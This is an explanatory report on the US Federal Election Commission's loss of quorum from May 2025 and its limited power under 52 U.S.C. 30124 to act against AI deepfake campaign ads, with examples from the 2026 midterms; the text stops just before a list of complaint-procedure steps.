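# The Federal Election Commission's 2025 loss of quorum and its effect on enforcement against AI deepfakes

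## How did the FEC lose its quorum, and what could it no longer do?

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers US federal campaign finance law and enforces it in civil cases. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA) limits the money in federal campaigns and requires much of it to be disclosed. In some circumstances, it also bars one candidate's campaign from falsely claiming to speak for another. Under FECA, the FEC needs four votes for almost every substantive decision. On 1 May 2025 it had three commissioners left, and from October it had two.

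The FEC therefore lacked a quorum, meaning enough members to cast those four votes, through the November 2026 midterm elections. During that campaign, candidates and party committees used deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images made or altered with AI that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Complaints that such an ad violates FECA go to the FEC.

### Six seats and four votes

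Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The President appoints its six commissioners with the Senate's consent, each to a single six-year term, and no more than three may belong to the same party. For most of the commission's history, Democrats and Republicans have held three seats each. FECA staggers the terms so that two end in April of every odd-numbered year, but the President does not have to name successors on time. A commissioner whose term has ended may stay on with full powers until a successor takes office, and many do. Shana Broussard, the Democrat who chaired the commission in 2026, had been such a "holdover" since April 2023.

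Under 52 U.S.C. 30106(c), the commission needs four votes to use powers set out in section 30107, and empty seats do not lower that number. A motion can pass with two members opposed on a full commission of six, but with only one opposed on a commission of five. Because no party may hold more than three seats, four votes always include someone from outside the largest party. In *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, Garrett (2025) notes that this makes four votes hard to reach even when all six members are present. If neither side gets four votes, the commission is deadlocked and takes no action. Without a quorum, however, it cannot use these powers even if all the remaining members agree.

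### The departures of 2025

Sean Cooksey, a Republican who had chaired the commission in 2024, resigned effective 20 January 2025 to become counsel to Vice President Vance, leaving five commissioners. President Trump then removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat and the chair at the time, in a letter dated 31 January that she made public on 6 February. By 7 February, the FEC's website listed her seat as vacant. The commission cancelled its next three open meetings and resumed on 27 March with four members, the minimum for a quorum.

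Allen Dickerson, a Republican, left on 30 April, the day his term ended, although the holdover rule would have let him stay. Three members remained: Broussard, her fellow Democrat Dara Lindenbaum and the Republican Trey Trainor. Trainor left on 3 October for an unsuccessful run for Congress in Texas, according to Greenwood's (2026) article *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections.

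Going by these dates, Weintraub's removal accounts for about five months of the gap. If she had stayed, the FEC would have kept its quorum until Trainor left in October, when the three remaining Democrats would have been one member short. The FEC would also have had four members on 1 May if either of the other two members who had left by then had stayed. The rest of the gap resulted from resignations and from the failure of the President and the Senate to fill the seats.

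### Was the removal of Weintraub lawful?

Weintraub described the letter as "purporting to remove me" and disputed its validity. On 12 February, eleven senators of the Democratic caucus supported her in a letter published by the Office of Senator Alex Padilla (2025). They argued that a President may not remove a commissioner without cause, and that FECA already provides a way to replace one. The President nominates a successor, and the sitting member serves until the Senate confirms that person. Trump could have nominated a successor on his first day in office, because Weintraub was already on the commission in 2008 and her single term had long since expired.

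The White House treated the matter as a choice of leadership. Garrett reports that a spokesperson said Trump had decided who he would like to chair the commission, and that it was not Weintraub. The administration's legal theory, which it also applied to dozens of officials at other agencies, was broader. It held that the Constitution lets the President remove members of independent commissions at will, and that statutes limiting their removal take away that power.

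The Supreme Court largely adopted that theory on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By six votes to three, it struck down the clause that let a President remove FTC commissioners only for cause. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported such clauses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that Article II vests the executive power in a single President, so he must be able to hold those who exercise it accountable by removing them. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding regulations, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court.

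Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt from the rule. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court had left the Reserve governors' protection from removal in place because of the Reserve's distinct history.

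*Slaughter* decided only the FTC's case, but its reasoning applies strongly to the FEC, which also makes binding rules for private parties and takes them to court. In one respect, FECA protects a dismissed commissioner less than the FTC's statute does, because it has no express clause on removal. The protection that the senators claimed has to be inferred from the fixed terms and the holdover rule. A defender of the FEC could argue that it is a special case, like the Federal Reserve, because it polices the President's own campaigns. But the FEC dates only from 1974 and has no tradition comparable to the Federal Reserve's. A court that heard Weintraub's case today would probably uphold her removal.

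A President who can dismiss commissioners at will can bring the FEC below the four members it needs for a quorum on his own, but he needs the Senate to restore them. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules as one of the tools Congress still has to check presidential control of such agencies, since senators can withhold their consent to nominees. It also warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

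### What stopped and what went on

Garrett lists the actions for which FECA demands four votes. From 1 May 2025 the FEC could not:

- make, amend or repeal rules, or issue and amend the forms on which campaigns report;
- issue advisory opinions, its formal answers to questions about whether a planned activity is lawful, on which the person who asked may rely;
- open investigations, hold hearings or refer cases to other enforcement agencies;
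- approve settlements, fines or audits;
- start lawsuits, or authorise its lawyers to defend new ones, including suits over its own inaction.

In practice, the commission could still litigate some cases. In *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*, Broussard (2026) wrote that it had been unable to litigate "most cases", and Garrett notes that work the commissioners had authorised before the loss of quorum could continue.

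The agency's staff continued to receive and publish campaign finance reports and check them for problems such as excessive contributions. They also ran training sessions and answered committees' questions about reporting. The general counsel's office still accepted complaints and wrote recommendations on whether there was "reason to believe" that a violation had occurred, the finding that opens an investigation. Only the commissioners can make that finding, so the backlog of undecided cases grew to more than 300.

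FECA, the FEC's regulations and its 2024 interpretive rule on AI all remained in force while the commission lacked a quorum. If the FEC regained a quorum, it could still pursue violations from that period, as long as the five-year limit on penalties had not run out. The Justice Department can prosecute criminal violations of campaign finance law without a vote by the FEC.

Trainor's departure in October 2025 changed nothing under the four-vote rule, but it mattered under the FEC's internal procedures. In December 2007, weeks before the FEC first lost its quorum, the commissioners added a section to Directive 10 that allows a commission of fewer than four to meet and settle modest business by majority vote: educational guides, certain staff appointments and basic administration. But a motion fails if all the votes in favour come from members of one party. The two remaining commissioners, Broussard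 and Lindenbaum, were both Democrats, so the directive, read literally, left them unable to approve even a new brochure. Garrett believes that the commission had never before been reduced to members of a single party.

The agency was also losing staff. According to Greenwood, its financial report for the 2026 fiscal year put the year's departures at about 229 years of institutional knowledge. The missing quorum is not an established cause of these departures, but they would leave a restored commission with fewer experienced people to work through the backlog.

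### Three earlier gaps

The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, each time for less than a year.

| Gap | Approximate length | How it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2008 | 6 months | Recess appointments expired; two members left | Senate confirmed new members |
| 31 August 2019 to 5 June 2020 | 9 months | Matthew Petersen resigned; three members left | Trainor took office |
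| 3 July to December 2020 | 6 months | Caroline Hunter resigned; three members left | Broussard, Cooksey and Dickerson took office |
| From 1 May 2025 | 19 months by early December 2026 | Dickerson resigned; three members left, later two | See below |

The latest gap is by far the longest, nearly as long as the other three combined. An earlier gap also covered a national election, the 2020 presidential race. The FEC had a quorum for only four weeks between the end of August 2019 and December 2020.

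During the 2008 gap, the two remaining members, one from each party, held public meetings to discuss requests for advisory opinions. They could not vote on the requests, but they hoped campaigns would find their comments useful in an election year. Some election lawyers objected that the pair had no authority to give guidance. The commission did not repeat the practice in 2019 or 2020.

### The nominations of 2026

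Trump made no nominations to the FEC in 2025. On 11 February 2026 he nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Stow would take Trainor's seat, with a term to April 2029, and Woodson would take Dickerson's, with a term to April 2031, according to *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*, a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie. Stow had worked with Trainor at the FEC. Woodson, a lawyer at the firm Wiley Rein, had worked for Lee Goodman, a former Republican chair, according to NOTUS's *Trump Nominates Two Republicans to FEC, Paving Path to End Monthslong ‘Shutdown’*. In *McConnell Statement on FEC Nominees*, Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, welcomed both nominations and looked forward to "a timely hearing", but the hearing took place nine months later.

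Democrats objected less to the two nominees than to the lack of a Democrat alongside them. In a letter the following month, eight senators complained that the White House had asked for a Democratic candidate, received a name months earlier and never vetted it (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*). The vacant Democratic seat had been Weintraub's until Trump removed her. The senators said the Senate had for years confirmed FEC members in bipartisan pairs, and they feared that Trump meant to interfere in open cases about his own campaign. In a June letter, the ranking Democrats on several committees made the same complaint about a wide range of agencies with bipartisan membership (Senate Democrats, 2026).

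The precedent is weaker than the first letter suggests. In May 2020, the Senate confirmed Trainor alone, by 49 votes to 43, although seats of both parties were empty. Narrow votes are not new either. In the Congressional Record (2022), a senator who deplored them gave the tallies for the other two Republicans confirmed in 2020 as 49 to 47 and 50 to 46. Adding two Republicans would not give their party control, because the commission would be split two to two, and even a third would leave them one short of the four votes needed. Democrats stood to lose a colleague whose vote could make up for a defection or an absence.

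Pressure to fill the seats came from both parties. On the first anniversary of the gap, Broussard urged the Senate to act and wrote that six commissioners would be best, "but we'll take four". The nominations remained pending through the summer and the election campaign, and in November 2026 the Republicans lost their Senate majority. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 6 November that a group of former Republican commissioners had written to John Thune, the majority leader, to urge a quick confirmation. They warned that Democrats could block the nominees indefinitely once they took over in January.

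The Rules Committee questioned Stow and Woodson for an hour on 17 November. Greenwood (2026), in *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*, described the hearing as part of a Republican race against the clock. On 1 December the committee sent both names to the full Senate on a party-line vote, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December on a group of more than 100 nominees that included Stow and Woodson, and Greenwood thought that morning that confirmation was likely. A press release from the same day, Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, describes the confirmation as having already happened. But Issue One, a political reform group, wrote the release before the vote, so it is not evidence of the result.

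Confirming both nominees would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party, so every decision on the list above would have to be unanimous. A single member could stop a motion by voting no, being ill or standing aside because of a conflict of interest, whereas stopping one on a full commission takes three members. Broussard told NOTUS that she expected quick decisions on requests for advisory opinions once the quorum returned, but also "additional work from the commissioners to get to four votes".

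## What could the FEC do about deepfakes before it lost its quorum?

Even with all six members, the FEC had little law to apply to deepfakes. No federal statute or regulation dealt specifically with AI in campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). The commission's only relevant power came from 52 U.S.C. 30124, titled *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* in the U.S. Code (2021). Congress wrote the older part of this section in the 1970s, after Watergate, to stop campaigns from posing as their opponents. Between May 2023 and September 2024, commissioners and advocates argued over whether it also covered deepfakes, but the commission left the main question open.

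### Two narrow prohibitions

Section 30124 has two subsections, which differ in whom they bind and in what the impostor must be trying to do.

| | Subsection (a) | Subsection (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Federal candidates, their employees and their agents | Any person |
| What it forbids | Fraudulently presenting oneself, or a group one controls, as acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party | Fraudulently presenting oneself as acting "for or on behalf of" any candidate or party |
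| Further condition | The matter is damaging to that other candidate or party | The purpose is to solicit contributions or donations |
| Origin | 1970s | 2002 |

Each subsection also bars the people it covers from knowingly joining a scheme to do what it prohibits. The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 110.16, repeats the statute almost word for word.

In the Federal Register (2002), the commission explained how it read subsection (a). Its example was a candidate who sends out letters that damage an opponent and falsely attributes them to that opponent. "Damaging" includes messages meant to suppress votes for the victim. The FEC presumes harm from the nature of the message, so the victim does not have to show a financial loss or lose the election. But the misrepresentation must be fraudulent, and since at least 1993 the FEC has read that to require an intent to deceive.

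Congress added subsection (b) because the FEC had been unable to act against strangers who raised money in a candidate's name. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* cites the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee," who raised nearly $50,000 while posing as a representative of the Republican Party. A federal court in Texas ruled against him in 2010. A fraudster who asked for donations with a clone of a senator's voice would break the law in the same way. Subsection (b) was the FEC's clearest authority over deepfakes, but it covered only fundraising.

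The commission could use only subsection (a) against attack ads, and that subsection does not bind super PACs or other outside groups. It also does not list party committees, so on its wording a party committee would violate it only when acting as a candidate's agent. Neither subsection bans false statements in general, so a candidate who lies about an opponent's voting record does not violate section 30124. FECA requires campaign ads to identify who paid for them, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the ads need not disclose that AI produced them.

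### Does a deepfake speak "for" its target?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the FEC to apply subsection (a) to deepfakes. In its *Second Submission* (2023), it argued that a candidate who uses a deepfake to show a rival saying invented words is speaking "for" that rival. According to the group, the video hides that the opposing campaign is the true speaker. The group considered the video fraudulent because the rival never said the words and the campaign intends viewers to believe otherwise, and damaging because it is designed to hurt the rival. Public Citizen would have exempted parody and prominently labeled deepfakes, since neither deceives anyone.

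Dickerson, then one of the three Republican commissioners, thought the FEC had no jurisdiction. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* reported that he thought the agency could police only two kinds of fraud: an agent of one candidate pretending to be the agent of another, and a fundraiser claiming a false affiliation. He said of the petitioners, "Instead of coming to us, they should take this up with Congress" (Evers-Hillstrom, in *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*).

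In June 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, his former medical adviser. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the Republican National Committee applied the same reading to these images, arguing that they were lawful as long as the DeSantis campaign did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for his campaign.

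The wording of subsection (a) favours Dickerson when an ad openly comes from the rival campaign, because the offender must misrepresent *himself* as acting for someone else. Suppose candidate Jones runs an ad with a fake clip of candidate Smith and appears at the end to say he approved it. Jones has misrepresented what Smith said, but he has not claimed to be Smith or to act for him.

Public Citizen's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "for *or* on behalf of". If "for" meant only "on behalf of", it would be redundant, so perhaps it means "in place of". Even then, the speaker would have to misrepresent himself. The argument is also stronger for invented speech than for invented conduct, because a campaign that fabricates a picture of a man hugging someone is hard to describe as "acting for" him.

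But some deepfakes fall within subsection (a) even on the narrow reading. The letters in the FEC's 2002 example also attributed invented statements to an opponent. An anonymous robocall in an opponent's cloned voice does the same, as does a fake video posted from an account that appears to be the opponent's. Subsection (a) covers both if a rival candidate's campaign is responsible. Cooksey accepted that the law already prohibited AI content that met its terms, but he thought most of what Public Citizen wanted to ban was closer to defamation, a matter for state courts.

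### Disclaimers in earlier cases

In decisions before AI, the FEC looked mainly at whether the audience could tell who had sent a message. In 1993 it cleared the National Republican Congressional Committee over a satirical mailing written as if by an opposing candidate, because the mailing identified its real sender. In 2014 it cleared Doug LaMalfa's campaign over a website that attacked a rival named Aanestad. The site may have damaged Aanestad, but it did not purport to come from him.

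The commission found reason to believe that Matta Tuchman, a Republican candidate in California, had broken the law in her 2000 campaign. Her campaign had used the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats on a letter attacking her Democratic opponent. The only sign of the true sender was in very small print on the back flap of the envelope.

Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner, drew a test from such cases in a 2018 policy statement, which Public Citizen attached to its petition. Under the test, an accurate disclaimer creates a strong presumption against misrepresentation, but an explicit falsehood about identity in the message itself can defeat that presumption. Public Citizen argued in its *Comment to FEC* that a deepfake defeats it in this way. Viewers who read "paid for by Jones" will still believe they are watching Smith unless the video is labeled as fake. Smith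 cannot easily rebut the video either, because he can only deny what people think they have seen for themselves.

That explains well why deepfakes deceive people, but it is a weaker argument about identity. Goodman also cited satire as a reason the 1993 mailing was lawful, which leaves some room to argue that a realistic fake would not be. But he noted that the mailing's disclaimer and return address were enough to avoid a violation because they showed readers who had sent it. An attack ad that names its sponsor also identifies its source. On these precedents, a candidate's deepfake ad probably violated subsection (a) if it was disguised as the opponent's own message, but probably not if it carried a clear payment disclaimer.

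The two sides also disagreed about the First Amendment. Cooksey expected courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, to any rule against deceptive AI ads, and to strike it down because less restrictive measures such as disclosure were available. Public Citizen replied that the Constitution does not protect fraud. That reply depends on whether a deepfake counts as fraud, which the two sides disputed. If a deepfake in an openly attributed ad is only a lie about an opponent, the Supreme Court's protection for false political speech becomes a serious obstacle to a rule.

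### From the first petition to the 2024 vote

Public Citizen filed its first petition on 16 May 2023, according to the draft notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023). On 22 June the commissioners split three to three along party lines on whether to publish that notice and invite comments, a step the FEC rarely refuses. The FEC's press release (2023) records only that the notice did not receive the required four votes.

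According to Public Citizen, the opponents doubted that the FEC had the authority and objected that the petition had not named the regulation it wanted to amend. Lindenbaum, the Democrat who chaired the commission that year, told the meeting that she shared the Republicans' doubts about authority, Roll Call reported. She still voted to take comments because they might give the FEC or Congress useful ideas.

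The second petition, dated 13 July, cited 11 CFR 110.16 and asked for much the same rule, which would have applied the existing penalties to candidates and agents who used deliberately false AI content without a clear label. This time the FEC voted unanimously, on 10 August, to invite comments (Swenson (2023), in *FEC moves toward potentially regulating AI deepfakes in campaign ads*). It received more than 2,000, including a joint submission from 52 members of Congress who supported a rule.

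The commission took up the matter again a year later, when the three Republicans circulated a draft refusal on 8 August 2024. Bloomberg Law's *US Election Officials to Decide on Rules for AI-Created Ads* (2024) reported that Cooksey and Lindenbaum announced later that month that they were working toward a "consensus resolution". The outcome was a different draft of the refusal, paired with an interpretive rule, a published statement of how the agency reads existing law. Two Democrats, Broussard and Lindenbaum, and two Republicans, Dickerson and Trainor, put it forward, according to the agenda for the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024).

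On 19 September, the commission approved an interpretive rule and a notice refusing a rulemaking. The FEC's press release (2024) gives no vote counts. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024), an article for a trade association of political consultants, reported that the commission first refused a rulemaking by three votes to one, with two abstentions, and then approved each document by five to one.

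The FEC needs more than three votes to dispose of a petition, so the three-to-one vote cannot have decided the matter. It was probably a failed vote on the Republicans' earlier draft, which had exactly three sponsors. The final count of five to one is more certain, because Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) also reports it and identifies Weintraub as the only commissioner opposed.

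### What "technology neutral" settled

The FEC's 2024 interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority*, describes section 30124 as "technology neutral", so a campaign that poses as its opponent breaks the law whether it uses AI, a forged signature or an altered document. The rule removed the possible defence that a law from the 1970s could not apply to AI, though hardly anyone had raised it.

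The rule did not decide whether a candidate who runs a fake video of an opponent is posing as that opponent. Under the rule, the legal question is whether the person "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for someone else. That wording is closer to Dickerson's reading than to Public Citizen's, but it does not rule out the latter. The FEC also gave no guidance on whether a payment disclaimer is enough to make a deepfake lawful, or on what counts as parody. In *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), its notice refusing the petition, the FEC said it would apply the law to particular technologies case by case.

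The interpretive rule has less force than the regulation Public Citizen requested. By its own terms, it creates no rights or duties and does not bind the commission or the public, so four commissioners could adopt a broader or narrower reading in the next case without first repealing it. A campaign that wanted an answer it could rely on would have had to request an advisory opinion about a particular ad.

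The commissioners who supported the result described it very differently. According to Torchinsky and Roberts, Cooksey stressed at the meeting that the rule introduced no new restriction on AI, and he warned the press not to misread it. In his written statement, he said that the FEC lacked technical expertise and that the dangers were still largely theoretical. In his 2024 Washington Examiner piece, *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way*, Trainor promised to keep pursuing impostors who used AI, but asked how the FEC could decide how much AI in an ad was too much.

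Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, called the rule "an important and bipartisan step" that gave campaigns clarity before the election, but also "a small piece of the puzzle", and looked to Congress to do more. Weintraub accepted that the statute was limited but thought the FEC could have done much more within it. According to The Regulatory Review, she thought the FEC could have issued a rule before November 2024 if it had moved faster, with criteria for identifying fraudulent misrepresentation and guidance on disclaimers.

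Public Citizen had already attacked the draft in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, said the rule resolved "a question that was never in doubt". His one consolation was that the compromise left the status of deepfakes open. Public Citizen planned to file complaints when suitable examples appeared.

The FEC deadlocked in the June 2023 vote, but five of its six members agreed on the refusal in September 2024. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the discussion at the September meeting that a majority believed the FEC had no authority to issue broader rules on AI. Even a full commission was therefore unlikely to write the regulation that Public Citizen wanted unless Congress changed the law.

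### Enforcement by a working commission

A case-by-case approach depends on four commissioners agreeing each time. They could often agree on other business. Covington's *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025), a law firm's review, lists new rules on candidates' use of campaign funds and an opinion on how a party and a Senate candidate could split the cost of television ads. But in these decisions the commissioners were giving campaigns permission or guidance, not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

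Enforcement against prominent politicians was harder. In a statement from Joe Biden's presidency, Weintraub said that no Republican commissioner had voted to approve a staff recommendation against Trump, citing staff reports in 28 cases. Weintraub is a Democrat who was on the losing side of those votes, and her count covers only one politician, so it does not establish how often the FEC deadlocked on enforcement overall. It is still relevant to deepfakes, because a complaint about a major candidate's attack ad would have the same partisan stakes.

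The commission could also fail to agree on section 30124 when little money was involved. In 2016 David Garrett set up a political committee, by his account as a joke, and solicited donations under the name "TrumpHuizenga2016". It took in $432.47, some of which he spent on restaurants and parking. In 2018 the FEC found reason to believe that the committee had violated subsection (b) by posing as the campaign of Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressional candidate. After an investigation, the FEC's lawyers recommended a finding against Garrett himself and settlement talks, but the commission did not approve this and dismissed the case. In a 2021 statement that Public Citizen also attached to its petition, Dickerson and Trainor explained that Garrett had apparently misused donors' money but had not violated subsection (b).

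The FEC had no comparable record on AI. Cooksey wrote on 19 September 2024 that the commission had not considered any enforcement matter or advisory opinion involving AI. No AI case is known from the seven months between then and the loss of quorum, but that is weak evidence that nobody complained, because the FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, and it closes them slowly. Commissioners were still explaining their votes on Matta Tuchman's 2000 letter in April 2004, and the case against Garrett's committee took more than four years. A complaint about a deepfake from the autumn of 2024 would probably still have been pending on 1 May 2025.

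## What would have happened to a complaint about a deepfake ad in the 2026 campaign?

Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC about a deepfake ad, and there were many such ads in the 2026 campaign. Without a quorum, a complaint could reach the agency's lawyers but go no further, because opening an investigation takes four commissioners. Many of the best-known ads would have been hard to punish anyway, since they came from a party committee or an outside group rather than a candidate.

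### Four ads

In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It showed him celebrating the ongoing government shutdown. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), the NRSC had turned online quotes from Schumer into video and audio.

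The following month, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, ran a deepfake video of Senator Jon Ossoff, the Democrat he wanted to challenge, and invented the words as well. In the video, the fake Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down. He adds that people tell him this would hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know: "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) quotes a Collins spokesperson saying the campaign would embrace "new tactics and strategies that pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage". Days after the video ran, Ossoff's campaign promised not to use deepfakes to mislead voters about its opponents' words or actions. It later declined to comment to Reuters on the ad.

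On 11 March 2026 the NRSC posted a nearly 90-second video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. A fake Talarico stands in front of a Texas flag and reads out social media posts. Even *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026), an article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, acknowledges that the posts are real, though all are at least several years old. In one, Talarico called radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The NRSC invented his delivery and his remarks between the posts, such as "So true" and "I love this one too." The words "AI-generated" appear in small, translucent type in the bottom right corner. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, told Reuters that Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words".

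Talarico was also the target of six AI ads that Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted over several days in June. The best known, a 15-second parody of "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music*, shows him in a dress like Julie Andrews's, singing invented lyrics about "changing the gender of all your offspring". *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, compares the ads with his record. In a 2023 interview, Talarico had said he loved the transgender children who came to the state capitol to "advocate for their humanity", but he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. The group did not answer Tuquero's questions. It paid six figures for the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), and the ads were shown on Facebook about 1.4 million times.

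Democrats used AI video too, though less often. Reuters called California Governor Gavin Newsom the most notable Democratic user because he frequently mocks Trump with deepfakes. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a campaign video for Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey that showed him beating Trump in a boxing ring. Jasmine Crockett, who lost the Texas primary to Talarico, used AI to make one of her crowds look bigger. As of March, the Democratic Party's national committees had not copied the NRSC's approach.

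### How many such ads were there?

The best available count of AI political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads with an AI disclaimer and check any that their coders flag as suspicious. Their spending estimates come from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company. The project published its first total in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a fuller one in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the October update in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

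| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified so far | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 16 October | 220 | At least $137 million |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and attributed 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. In Wesleyan's September count, Republican candidates and their supporters accounted for 80 percent of the ads, and Democratic candidates and their supporters for 11 percent. The two sources may use different definitions.

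Wesleyan calls its figures an undercount because AI often goes unnoticed. But its list covers every visible use of AI, so it does not show how many of the ads were deepfakes. In September, 69 percent of the ads had no AI disclaimer, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the share above 70 percent in October. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, since labeled ads are easier to find.

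### Would the ads count as fraudulent misrepresentation?

The FEC has not ruled on any of the four ads, so any judgment about whether they broke the law is an interpretation of the wording of section 30124 and the commission's older cases about letters and websites.

Of the three ad makers, Collins is the easiest to bring under subsection (a), which binds federal candidates and their agents. Ossoff was also a candidate, and the FEC would presume that the invented confession damaged him. The case would depend on whether Collins had misrepresented himself as speaking for Ossoff. He had under Public Citizen's reading, because the video attributes Collins's script to his opponent, but not under Dickerson's, provided that viewers could tell whose ad it was. Collins's spokesperson said the new tactics would "deliver our message directly to voters". That helps the defence a little because it treats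 the video as the campaign's own speech, but a statement to a reporter does not tell viewers who is speaking.

Congress could settle the point by passing the *AI Ads Act* (2026), a pending bill that would "clarify" that the prohibition includes misrepresentation through AI-generated content. Supporters of the broad reading can cite the word "clarify" as evidence that the law already covers deepfakes, while opponents can argue that the bill would then be unnecessary.

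A complaint against the NRSC would face a problem earlier, because subsection (a) does not list party committees. The complainant would need evidence that the NRSC had made the video as a particular candidate's agent, and a shared interest in winning would not be enough. In March 2026 the Republicans had not even chosen their Texas nominee, and the NRSC was backing Senator John Cornyn in a runoff against Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general.

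A complaint about the Schumer video would also face the problem that subsection (a) protects candidates and parties, and Schumer's seat is not up for election until 2028. The complainant would have to show that Schumer had already raised or spent enough money to count as a candidate under FECA, or that the video was passed off as coming from the Democratic Party.

Citizens for Sanity is an outside group, so subsection (a) would apply only if it had acted as an agent of Paxton, who by June was Talarico's opponent. Subsection (b) applies to everyone, including nonprofits and party committees, but only when they solicit money. Nothing in the published descriptions of the four ads suggests that any included a request for donations.

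Even if the NRSC were covered, it could argue that most of the Talarico video is accurate quotation. A campaign may hire an actor to read an opponent's posts aloud, and the NRSC could say its deepfake is a more vivid version of that. This is a good defence of the posts, but not of the remarks inserted between them. Talarico never said "So true" about his old post, and adding it makes him seem to endorse the post again in 2026. A charge of fraud would have to rest on those few seconds and on the impression that he recorded the video himself.

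### Labels and parody

How much an AI label matters depends on what the alleged fraud is. Dickerson thought the offence was hiding who is speaking, in which case the notice of who paid for the ad matters most and an AI label adds little. But if the offence is passing off a fake as real, a clear AI label is close to a complete defence, as Public Citizen's own petition accepted.

The argument over the Talarico video would then be about whether its watermark was prominent enough. Weissman, of Public Citizen, told Common Dreams that it was "all but invisible" and "sort of like an admission of wrongdoing". The FEC has found small print inadequate before, in Matta Tuchman's case, where the sender's name appeared on the back flap of the envelope. However, the name identified who had sent the letter, not whether its contents were authentic. The NRSC could also argue that a campaign intent on deceiving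 people would not have added a watermark. That argument has some force, but a watermark that most viewers miss does little to correct the impression the video gives them.

The NRSC has a stronger defence for its April deepfake of Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. According to Caldwell, that video also has a watermark, and a narrator says at the beginning and end that it is a "dramatic reading".

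It is less clear what labels the Schumer, Ossoff and *Sound of Music* videos carried. The *Sound of Music* video may not have needed a label, because few viewers would believe that a Senate candidate had put on a dress and filmed a musical number about giving hormones to girls. If viewers recognise the video as a joke, it does not deceive them about who is speaking, and an intent to deceive is hard to prove. Tuquero found that the song misstates Talarico's position, but section 30124 does not forbid lies about what an opponent believes.

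Calling an ad satire is a weaker defence when the scene looks plausible. An ad from Paxton's primary campaign showed a fake Cornyn dancing with Crockett while a narrator claimed that the two were secretly in step. Viewers can tell from the start that an outlandish song is a joke, but here they had to wait for small type at the end, which described some of the AI content as satire. Subsection (a) applied to Paxton because he was a candidate, but a complaint would probably still have failed, because showing Cornyn dancing is not the same as claiming to speak or act on his behalf.

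Of the four ads, the Ossoff video would have been the strongest basis for a complaint, but even that complaint would have needed four commissioners to adopt an interpretation of the law that the FEC had never endorsed.

### The path of a complaint

FECA sets out the procedure in 52 U.S.C. 30109. With a quorum, a complaint about Collins's video would go through these steps:

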